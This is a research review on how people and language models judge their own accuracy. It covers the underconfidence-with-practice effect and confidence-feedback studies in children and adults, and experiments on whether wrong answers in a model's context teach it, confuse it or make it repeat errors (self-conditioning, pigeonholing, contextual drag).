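People can also become worse at predicting their performance as it improves. Psychologists often ask people who are learning word pairs for a judgement of learning, an estimate of how likely they are to recall the answer on a later test. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002) had people study the same list several times, with a test after each round. People were slightly overconfident in the first round and markedly underconfident from the second round on.

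After repeated practice, people tend to underestimate how much they will recall. This is called the underconfidence-with-practice effect. Koriat and colleagues found it whether or not people were told if their answers were right, whether or not they could set their own pace, and with different rewards for correct answers. It appeared both when people judged each pair and when they estimated their score for the whole list. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (2025), a review, describes an earlier experiment by Asher Koriat in which recall rose from 55% to 85% over several rounds, while people's estimates rose only half as much, from 50% to 65%.

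In 2007 Bridgid Finn and Janet Metcalfe traced the effect to memory for the past test. To judge whether they will recall "pond" next time, people think back to whether they recalled it last time. This is a sensible shortcut, but it leaves out whatever they have learned since the test, so a word pair they once failed still seems unknown after they have learned it.

Suppose someone recalls 55 of 100 pairs on the first test, studies the list again, and can now recall those 55 and 30 more. If they rely entirely on the first test, they will predict a score of 55 and get 85, which makes them underconfident by 30 points. But they know all 55 pairs they feel sure of and only 30 of the 45 they feel unsure of, so their judgements have an AUROC of 0.82, well above chance. Remembering a failure can therefore distort a person's overall confidence and still help them tell which pairs they know.

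Koriat, Ma'ayan and colleagues (2006) proposed a different explanation. When people study "frog" and "pond" together, "pond" can seem easier to recall than it will be when they see only "frog". This illusion, called foresight bias, inflates their first estimates. A test gives them better cues to what they will recall, which reduces the inflation. In three experiments, underconfidence with practice was strongest for pairs that produce a strong foresight bias.

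The effect was weaker when people made their judgements after a delay and saw only the first word of each pair. A delay with both words visible did not weaken it. This result fits either explanation, because someone who sees only "frog" can try to recall "pond", and that attempt is better evidence than the memory of an old test or the impression that the answer looks easy.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on confidence

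If people struggle to compare outcomes with their own confidence, making the comparison for them after every answer should help. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) tested this with 214 Swiss kindergarten children with an average age of 6.4. In 12 sessions on a tablet, two groups of children learned which food each animal in a story liked, chose the food from four pictures, and pointed to one of four smiley faces to show how sure they were.

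One group of children heard only whether each choice was right, while a second group also heard whether their confidence was appropriate. For example, a child who was unsure of a wrong choice heard that it was good to be uncertain, while a child who was very sure of it heard that this was a pity. A control group spent the 12 sessions on a game that trained attention and self-control, with no memory task and no feedback. Before and after the training, all the children learned the meanings of 16 Japanese characters and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.

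Neither feedback group improved more than the control group, although the researchers had expected both kinds of feedback to help and confidence feedback to help more. Overconfidence among the children as a whole fell slightly, from 34 to 28 percentage points. Discrimination, the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, was 0.51 points on the seven-point scale before the training and 0.53 after.

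Even the small fall in overconfidence is probably weak evidence that the children judged themselves better. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 40% between the two tests, so their average confidence must have gone from about 69% to 68%. They were less overconfident mainly because they got more answers right.

The groups differed in one way during training. Discrimination rose slightly from session to session with confidence feedback and fell slightly with outcome feedback. The difference was small (0.02 points per session) and had disappeared by the final test, which used a different task and scale.

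Some earlier experiments with children had better results. Kolloff and colleagues describe a six-session study of seven- and eight-year-olds in which confidence feedback improved monitoring and outcome feedback did not. In another study, an experimenter gave six-year-olds feedback in person. Confidence feedback again worked best, although the children remained highly confident in about 70% of their errors. Children with a larger working memory benefited more. Six-year-olds may struggle to keep track of the answer, their confidence and the feedback on both. They may also pay more attention to a person than to a tablet.

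In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) gave one group of adults feedback on their confidence over eight sessions of a perceptual task, and another group feedback on their answers. The two groups did about equally well on the task, but only confidence feedback strengthened the link between confidence and accuracy. The improvement extended to new images and to a memory task. If the improvement is real, it is the best evidence that people can learn a general skill of judging their own accuracy. However, the participants' instructions were inconsistent and the reward scheme had problems, and these flaws could explain the apparent gains.

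Practice can also improve people's estimates without feedback on them. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) studied 164 people who initially underestimated themselves. Their underconfidence fell from 14.5 to 6.3 points on average over the experiment. The drop was significant both in the group that received feedback on their judgements and in the group that did not, so without the second group, all of the improvement would have looked like an effect of feedback.

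### What to expect of other learners

These findings suggest that any learner that sees which of its answers were wrong will adjust its overall confidence more easily than it improves its discrimination. It can correct its average confidence just by knowing how many answers were wrong. To discriminate better, it has to learn what the questions it gets wrong have in common. Someone who keeps mistaking a country's largest city for its capital, for example, could become less sure specifically when naming a largest city as the capital. If the errors have no such pattern, the learner can learn little from them beyond their number. Even the shift in overall confidence is not certain, since outcomes alone barely helped Benson and Önkal's forecasters.

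The other prediction is that people who remember failing a question may go on doubting themselves about it, even after a correction has taught them the answer.

Both predictions should be applied to language models with caution, because reading a transcript differs from remembering. People forget how confident they were and lose count of their errors, while a model has every answer, rating and correction in its context word for word and could in principle work out its own calibration graph. But the transcript also keeps the model's failures from fading. The people in the 1980 follow-up were still relatively well calibrated up to a year after their training, whereas a model's gains last only as long as the transcript does.

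## The case that corrected mistakes teach a model

The right answer alone shows a model one way to solve a problem, but adding a wrong answer also shows where a plausible attempt fails. Suppose a box holds four bags of cookies, each bag holds 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The right solution is to multiply 80 cookies by 20 calories, which gives 1,600. A wrong solution might start with the correct figure of 400 calories per bag, but then divide by the number of bags instead of multiplying, which gives 100. Seeing both solutions shows the model that the error is in the last step, and the same kind of step may fail in the next problem.

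The argument is even stronger for self-monitoring. To tell right answers from wrong ones, a model must learn what wrong ones look like, and a prompt containing only right answers has no examples of them. A set of corrected errors also gives the model a chance to detect what the mistakes have in common.

### Worked examples that include wrong answers

The cookie problem comes from Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, who compared three kinds of prompt. Each prompt began with eight worked examples:

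- The right-only prompt gave each question with a correct step-by-step answer.
- The paired prompt put a wrong answer before the correct one.
- The explained prompt also put an explanation between the two, which identified the mistake and how to fix it.

After the examples, the model had to solve a new question, correct a wrong answer, or label an answer as right or wrong. Before labelling an answer, it had to explain its verdict.

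The experiment tested seven models, four of them versions of Command R and Command R+ from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. The questions came from four mathematics datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), ASDiv (more varied school problems), AQuA (algebra from postgraduate admissions tests) and PRM800K (competition problems).

The paired prompt beat the right-only prompt in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average gain was 1.6 points for solving, 4.4 for editing and 5.6 for labelling. Adding explanations did not help. The paired prompt beat the version with explanations in 88% of combinations, even though GPT-4 wrote the explanations and was stronger than most of the models tested.

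Wrong answers also make a prompt longer, which could help on its own. Alazraki and colleagues therefore tested a prompt with fourteen examples and only right answers, which was about as long as the paired prompt with eight examples. The paired prompt still did better in more than 80% of cases, so including wrong answers usually helped more than adding six right ones.

However, the wrong answers came from three older models (LLaMA 30B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), so none of the models tested saw its own mistakes, and the prompt only labeled the answers incorrect. The experiment supports the idea that errors are informative, but it doesn't test what happens when a model reads errors presented as its own.

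### Does the model get better at spotting errors?

Labelling is the task closest to self-monitoring, and its results vary much more than the average suggests. The labelling scores below are weighted F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with how often it gives the label to answers that deserve it. The weighting makes the more common label count more. The solving scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

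| Model and dataset | Labelling: right-only | Labelling: paired | Labelling: explained | Solving: right-only | Solving: paired | Solving: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R, GSM8K | 50.5 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| Command R+ Refresh, GSM8K | 46.9 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 75.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, AQuA | 66.6 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| WizardLM, AQuA | 76.6 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
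| Command R+, PRM800K | 16.1 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 23.9 | 21.1 | 18.1 |

On school arithmetic, Command R became much better at labelling answers but slightly worse at solving problems. Command R+ Refresh became much better at solving problems, while its labelling hardly changed.

Three of the 28 pairings of model and dataset, all Command models on competition problems, also account for more than 60% of the average labelling gain. The two models best at solving problems gained little or nothing. Averaged over the four datasets, WizardLM's labelling score rose by 1.4 points and Llama 3 70B's fell by about 5.

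The largest gains may reflect a change in how readily models label answers as wrong. Random guessing between two labels gives a weighted F1 of at least 50, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. Command R+ scored only 16.1 on competition problems with the right-only prompt, so it probably gave nearly every answer the same label, and that label was usually incorrect. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are wrong. A checker that labels them all as right scores 7, and one that labels them all as wrong scores 71, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Command R+ could have gained its 43 points just by labeling more answers as wrong after reading eight wrong answers.

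Other evidence suggests that the models did learn something about errors. Four expert raters scored 300 of the models' explanations for their verdicts on school arithmetic, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 0.68 with the right-only prompt, 0.98 with the paired prompt and 1.01 with the explained prompt. One answer under review called the number of fish in an aquarium $x$ and stopped there. With the right-only prompt, the model approved this answer and said that it gave 14 fish per aquarium, a number that is wrong and appears nowhere in the answer. With the paired prompt, the model objected that the answer never finished the calculation. The ratings partly depend on the threshold, because a model that approves a wrong answer can hardly explain what is wrong with it, but a model needs more than a greater tendency to reject answers to identify the actual fault.

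The models may also have learned what mistakes particular models make. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B supplied the answers to be labelled and were two of the three sources of wrong examples. If this overlap helped, a model's own errors might similarly help it check its own work.

### Corrections of a model's own predictions

In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) showed models their own errors, and the models got worse at sorting short texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. They used 17 datasets and four open models with six to eight billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but a preliminary test with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

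The procedure starts with eight texts and their correct labels. The model labels each text using the other seven as examples, then labels a new text using all eight. The final prompt shows each of the eight texts with the model's label followed by the correct one. The new text comes last, with the model's first label, and the model has to supply the correct label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense varied how many of the model's labels for the eight texts were wrong, from none to all.

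One of their prompts asks the model to say what type of answer a question calls for. Four of its eight first labels were wrong:

| Question about | Model's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The tallest mountain | entity | location |
| How many eyes a bat has | numeric | numeric |
| The meaning of Ms., Miss and Mrs. | description | abbreviation |
| The meaning of IQ | abbreviation | abbreviation |
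| Richard Nixon's achievements | human | entity |
| The C programming language | description | description |
| The father of psychology | human | human |
| The top oil-producing countries | numeric | location |
| What stars are made of | description | ? |

The correct label for the last question is "entity", and the corrections give the model little help in finding it. The model had used "description" for two of the examples, correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other. The only example whose correct label is "entity" is about Nixon, and the model had labeled it "human". The clearest pattern is that the first label is wrong half the time, which gives the model a reason to change its answer but no guidance on when.

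When none of the first labels was wrong, the models scored almost exactly the same with the corrective prompt as with an ordinary one, because they repeated their first labels. Their scores with the corrective prompt fell as the share of errors rose. On film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, Llama 3.1 scored 86.3 when half the examples were errors, 40.5 when three quarters were and 12.9 when all were. With ordinary prompts that showed the same texts and only the correct labels, it scored 90.2, 85.2 and 86.0.

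### Confusion or label switching

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse the models and disrupt their understanding of the task. A simpler explanation is that the models learn from the examples to switch labels. When all eight first labels are wrong, the examples fit the rule that the correct label is never the model's first one.

These explanations imply different scores on datasets with two equally common categories. A confused model that guessed would score about 50. A model that always switched its answer would be right only on the texts it had first got wrong, so it would score about 100 minus its original score. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories and is close to ordinary accuracy here. The table compares the prediction for switching with the results when all eight examples were errors.

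| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | Expected from always switching | Corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SST-2 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1, film reviews (MR) | 81.8 | 18.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1, customer reviews (CR) | 91.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, SST-2 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews (MR) | 90.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, customer reviews (CR) | 84.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |

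These scores are close to what switching would produce, but not to what confusion would. A model can score 9.8 on a two-way choice only if it usually knows the right answer and gives the other one. Llama 3.1's result on news articles with four possible topics also fits switching. Its score fell from 83.6 to 13.5, which is below the 25 it would get by guessing but near the maximum of about 16 it could expect if it always switched.

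The models therefore did learn from their corrected mistakes, but they learned the wrong thing. Seeing eight errors out of eight suggests that the model is always wrong, when it is right about 86% of the time on SST-2. People make a similar overall adjustment when they see their calibration graphs, but the models' adjustment does more damage because they have to change their answers instead of just lowering their confidence.

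The corrections made little difference when the prompt contained a realistic share of errors, which is a fairer test. With two errors among the eight examples, Llama 3.1 scored 90.7 on SST-2, compared with 91.2 with an ordinary prompt. The corrections did help in a few cases. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, they raised Llama 3.1's score from 80.5 to 84.6 when half the examples were errors, and from 81.6 to 86.6 when three quarters were. With 14 categories, seeing which ones the model mixes up may be useful. But these are two of many comparisons, each averaged over only five random selections of examples. When all eight examples were errors, the score fell to 12.8.

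Filling ordinary prompts with texts the model had got wrong, and showing only the correct labels, did not improve results either. That is a poor sign for methods that use errors only to select examples, such as the one in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), which uses wrong answers to find more correct examples to show.

These results don't contradict those of Alazraki and colleagues. A one-word label has no steps, so contrasting a wrong label with a right one can't show which step failed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that corrections may work better for reasoning in several steps. Their models also had to decide whether to keep a first answer, whereas Alazraki's models either started afresh or edited an answer already identified as wrong. The models also differed in size, and only one study used the model's own errors. Because the studies differ in so many ways,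 comparing them can't show whether a model's own errors are less useful than other models' errors.

### Lessons without the errors

A prompt can also include the lesson from an error without the error itself. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known early method for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The agent attempts a task, gets feedback on the result, writes a short reflection on what may have gone wrong, and reads it before trying again. In-context principle learning, which Tianjun Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, extended the idea to new questions. The model makes mistakes on a few practice questions, compares them with the right answers, and writes general principles that go into the prompt for other questions.

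*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of errors with lessons. Its agent performed tasks on websites, judged for itself whether each attempt had succeeded, and wrote short strategies or warnings for later tasks. The study compared this kind of memory with two others, one that kept full records of past attempts and one that kept reusable routines. All three were designed or adapted to use either successes alone or both successes and failures. The table shows the share of shopping tasks completed with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 39.0% without memory.

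| What the memory contained | From successes only | From successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Written lessons | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Full records of attempts | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Reusable routines | 44.4% | 42.2% |

Failures helped most when the agent had turned them into lessons, but the evidence is weak. The gain from 46.5% to 49.7% on 187 shopping tasks is a difference of six tasks, which could easily be chance. The memories also differ in ways other than whether they show the error. A full record of a failed attempt is long and mostly irrelevant to the next task, so it might not help even if reading errors did no harm.

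The agent judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time, so it must have drawn some of its warnings from successes and some of its strategies from failures. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate, the success rate barely changed. Either the lessons still work when a good many attempts are mislabelled, or much of their value doesn't depend on whether the attempt really failed.

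Models that reason at length before answering may particularly need lessons rather than examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models correct, high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models copied steps from the examples even when the new problem needed different ones. When a model first extracted general insights from the example and then solved the problem with the example removed, it did better than with no help. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also improved, from 34% to 48%.

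Wang and colleagues didn't show the models any wrong answers, so their results don't reveal how reasoning models respond to errors. But if even correct solutions mislead reasoning models, these models may not see the gains that Alazraki and colleagues found in older ones.

More recent work has tested whether lessons from failure are better than ordinary good advice. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, studied agents that have to prove a program does what it should. Human experts diagnosed failed proofs and wrote procedures to prevent similar failures. One common failure is to prove a claim only for inputs that leave the program nothing to do, such as those for which a loop never runs.

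The test used 31 small programs in a language whose symbols had changed meaning, so that a minus sign could mean addition. Every agent received the full rules for an acceptable proof. Some also received generic advice about planning and checking, and others received an equally long excerpt from the experts' procedures. Each agent had one attempt per program.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and lessons from failures |
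|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 | 18 | 16 |

None of the differences is clearly distinguishable from chance. The lessons helped Luna cover the full range of inputs for one program instead of only the trivial case, but the reverse happened for another program. DeepSeek had a small budget for each attempt and ran out more often with the lessons, which may have kept it from completing some proofs.

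In an earlier, looser comparison, the lessons appeared to help much more, with 84% of Luna's attempts accepted against 73% without them. However, the agents without lessons had received less complete rules, so some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions. Most studies of learning from failure have no control with equally long generic advice, so they too may overstate the benefit.

Current models can write useful notes for themselves. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol studied 12 sample database questions and wrote guidance aimed at accuracy, which raised its score on other questions by 19 points. A second set of notes, more than 60 times as long and about how the databases were organised, modestly lowered its score. The model drew its notes from the sample runs in general, so the gain may come more from knowing the databases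 than from learning from mistakes.

Current evidence suggests that a model can benefit from a mistake without seeing it, but nobody has shown that giving only the lesson works better. Alazraki and colleagues found that explanations added nothing when the prompt included the wrong answer, but they didn't test explanations without the wrong answer. The studies of agents measured whether they succeeded at their tasks, not whether they knew when they had failed. A written warning, such as "check that the largest city is really the capital", could plausibly help with both.

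### Are confident errors easier to correct?

People correct their confident errors more readily than their hesitant ones, which is known as the hypercorrection effect. If the same were true of language models, their most confident errors would be the most useful to correct. No one appears to have tested this directly.

The standard experiment would need changes, because a model that is asked the same question again can copy the answer from its context, however confident it was at first. A useful test would have to use related questions that the correction helps to answer, and compare the benefit of correcting confident errors with that of correcting hesitant ones.

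The closest evidence comes from *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Models tried each question up to ten times, and after each wrong answer they received feedback from a model that had the solution. The feedback could explain the error but not reveal the final answer. The models improved, mostly in the first few rounds, but stayed below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

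The results on confidence differ between versions of *Feedback Friction*. An earlier analysis measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the model's first answer to five-digit multiplications, and found no clear relation to later improvement. The published version used semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers have the same meaning each time it is asked. By that measure, confident errors were harder to correct, the opposite of hypercorrection.

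Retrying alone could explain this result, even if confidence doesn't make a model resist correction. A model whose answers vary may sometimes reach the right one by chance over ten attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time can't, so it would improve less even if the feedback influenced both equally. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to let models retry the same questions without feedback.

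## The case that a model repeats the mistakes it sees

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, using vast amounts of human writing. Mistakes in that writing tend to cluster. Someone who gets two of the first ten sums on a worksheet wrong will probably make more mistakes on the rest than someone who gets all ten right, so an accurate model of text should predict more errors after earlier ones. If it does the same in its own conversations, it will make more errors after reading its previous mistakes, even on sums it could do correctly in a new conversation.

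An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model treats the worksheet as the work of either a careful writer, who gets 1% of sums wrong, or a careless one, who gets 30% wrong, and starts out 95% sure that the writer is careful. After ten right answers, it should expect the next to be wrong about 1% of the time. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, the probability that the writer is careless is

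$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7^8}{0.05 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7^8 + 0.95 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^8} \approx 0.75,$$

and the chance that the next answer is wrong rises to about 23%. A model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly. Training on text with this pattern pushes its predictions the same way. Developers later train models to give correct and helpful answers, which may weaken the habit or remove it.

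A model's earlier answers influence its later ones, even when the questions differ. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and then asked a different question. The first answer changed the odds of a "Yes" to the second question, although the conversation included no instruction to be consistent. In the smallest chat models, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%, so the influence was spread more widely. But the first answer didn't have to be a mistake, so this experiment doesn't show that errors lead to more errors.

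### A running total with errors in it

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that a lack of knowledge can hardly explain the mistakes. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If the user names "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in that order, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7.

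A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early slip doesn't make every later answer wrong by definition. For example, if the model wrote 67 instead of 57 after "coach", the right answer after "doubt" is 3.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and a model that stayed 99% accurate would have a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than an even chance of completing 15.

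The fall in accuracy could come from the conversation getting longer or from errors accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that some histories were entirely correct and others contained a chosen share of wrong answers in the same format. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

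Sinha and colleagues found that models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, and it kept falling as their share rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model's error rate rises when its context contains earlier errors presented as its own.

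Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but still got worse as the researchers added them. This fits the proposed mechanism, since larger models are better at predicting text and so should be better at picking up a pattern of errors.

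The scoring would mark a model wrong if it noticed an old mistake and returned to the true total, because it had not continued from the last total. This is unlikely to explain the results, because the models could hardly have recalculated a total over 100 turns. They had to answer without any reasoning, and even the largest could not add more than about six numbers in one step.

### New errors and old ones

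An error can also last because the model copies it forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long ledger without reasoning and number each record. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. About 100 records in, Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number.

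Those later answers would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each adds one to the previous answer. The model passed on an old error without making new ones, so one reliable correction could in principle repair all the later answers. Self-conditioning is worse because it produces new errors that each need correcting.

Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before every record made the count fail in all 20 runs, even with no planted error. Experiments that add errors to a conversation therefore need a control conversation of the same length without the added errors.

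It is harder to tell whether self-conditioning happens in real work. Sinha and colleagues read records of agents' failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent also makes one error after another when a task is too hard for it, without the first error causing the second.

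In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. These records show that agents often work for many steps with an uncorrected error in their context, the condition that Sinha and colleagues created artificially. They can't show that reading the first error caused the later ones.

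### The same wrong answer again

Sinha and colleagues asked for a new sum at every turn, whereas *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same question. The model read the question, a wrong answer in its own turn, and then the question again, with no comment on the answer. Some conversations repeated this exchange up to ten times. In the spatial reasoning and coding tests, the wrong answer was usually the mistake the model made most often.

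The spatial problems were about the intersections and orientations of shapes. After two wrong answers, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.6% for GPT-4.1, from 64.9% to 38.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 84.6% to 79.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are relative falls of 64%, 41% and 6%. The average is 37%, but the fall was much smaller for the most accurate model. In coding, five wrong answers lowered the success rate of the same three models by 36% on average. The coding test gave each model 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, so it doesn't measure how much errors lower success on problems the model usually solves.

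Nam and colleagues also tested seven smaller open models on multiple-choice questions, using randomly chosen wrong options as the errors. They varied the number of wrong answers for three of the models and measured average accuracy over six sets of questions on science, reasoning and social situations.

| Model | No wrong answers | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 44.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
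| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 52.3% | 49.3% |

The first wrong answer caused the largest single drop in accuracy in every model, and each further repetition lowered accuracy more. The size of the drop again varied widely around the average. Qwen3-4B lost only about two points on ARC, a set of school science questions, even after five wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, well below the 25% it could get by guessing.

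A model scores below chance if something draws it to a particular wrong answer. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so a model that erred at random would pick the wrong answer it had been shown in about a third of its errors. After five repetitions, the seven models picked it in 65% to 94% of their errors.

When the models copied an earlier answer, they often gave up a better one that they would have found on their own. The conversation gives the model no evidence that the repeated answer is right. Copying is not always unreasonable, since a user who has accepted the same answer five times might be content with it, but a user who keeps asking might equally be dissatisfied.

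Models also repeat mistakes that they haven't been shown. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models answered a question directly and then solved it again with full reasoning, apparently without seeing the first answer. They often reached the same wrong answer. So if a model repeats an error after being shown it, that alone is weak evidence that seeing the error caused the repetition. Nam and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they compare the same model on the same questions with and without showing it the errors.

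### False certainty

The shown answers also made the models' responses more uniform. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and measured how widely the answers were spread over the four options, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of attempts in which the model chose option $k$. Entropy is 2 bits if the model chooses all four options equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A model that splits its 50 answers 25, 15, 5 and 5 has an entropy of about 1.69 bits, while one that gives the same answer 49 times out of 50 has an entropy of about 0.14.

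After Gemma-2-2B had read the same wrong answer five times, its average entropy on GPQA questions fell from 0.89 bits to 0.14, meaning it nearly always gave the same answer to a given question. Its accuracy on the full set of questions was 3%.

Researchers often measure a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree, on the reasonable assumption that a model that keeps reaching the same answer probably knows it. That assumption fails when the model sees the same mistake before every attempt, because the answers then agree as a result of the shared mistake.

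Reading correct answers narrowed the responses about as much as reading wrong ones. Gemma-2-2B's entropy fell to 0.09 bits after five correct answers and 0.14 bits after five wrong ones, while Qwen3-4B's was slightly lower after the wrong ones. If responses are nearly unanimous whether they are right or wrong, agreement can no longer be used to distinguish the two. The model has then lost discrimination, meaning that its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as accuracy.

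Nam and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, and a model might report 40% confidence while giving the same answer every time. But stated confidence isn't a dependable safeguard either. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on questions about passages that give a familiar word a special meaning, such as a term that a contract defines elsewhere. Without the definition, models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, even with no wrong answer in the context, and neither the repetition nor their stated confidence was a reliable sign of the error.

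### Wrong solutions and reasoning models

Reasoning before answering might stop a model from repeating its mistakes, because a model that works out each answer doesn't have to rely on what earlier answers looked like. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it replies. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

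Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found the opposite in a different setting. They gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two wrong draft solutions. They asked the models to check each draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then solve the problem. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model sometimes read its own work but often another model's. Either way, they put the draft in the user's message and did not present it as the model's own.

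The problems came from eight sources, including mathematics competitions, science questions and a number puzzle. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the draft-writing models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. In another version, they repeatedly told the model that the draft's final answer was incorrect and warned against copying it. The table shows accuracy for some of the models when they were given one draft.

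| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 40.5% | 80.5% |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA Diamond | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |

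Stronger models' scores dropped less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. Of the other three competitions, Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed the same on two, and GPT-5's rose slightly on one. These tests used only 10 to 21 problems from each competition, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The Game of 24 shows how the drafts caused mistakes. The player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each once. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a wrong draft might be (7 − 4) × 8 + 8, which equals 32. A model that changes the final plus to a minus keeps the draft's structure and gets 16. It needs a different structure to reach a solution such as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

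Cheng and colleagues represented each answer as a tree of numbers and operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Models gave answers closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. This held when the prompt marked the draft as wrong, and when the researchers removed a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from it. Staying close to the draft went along with much lower accuracy here, though it isn't necessarily bad, since most of a draft may be right.

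The same problem can appear when a model reads only its own work. When GPT-OSS-20B reread its previous solutions to competition problems and tried again over several rounds, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### When reasoning protects a model

Both studies tested Qwen3 reasoning models, so model family can't explain why only one found protection, but the experiments differed in almost everything else.

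| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A new, easy addition at every turn | A hard problem that the draft also tries to solve |
| Error | A wrong number | A complete wrong solution |
| Position | The model's own earlier turns | The user's message |
| Instruction | Give the next total | Check the draft, then solve the problem |

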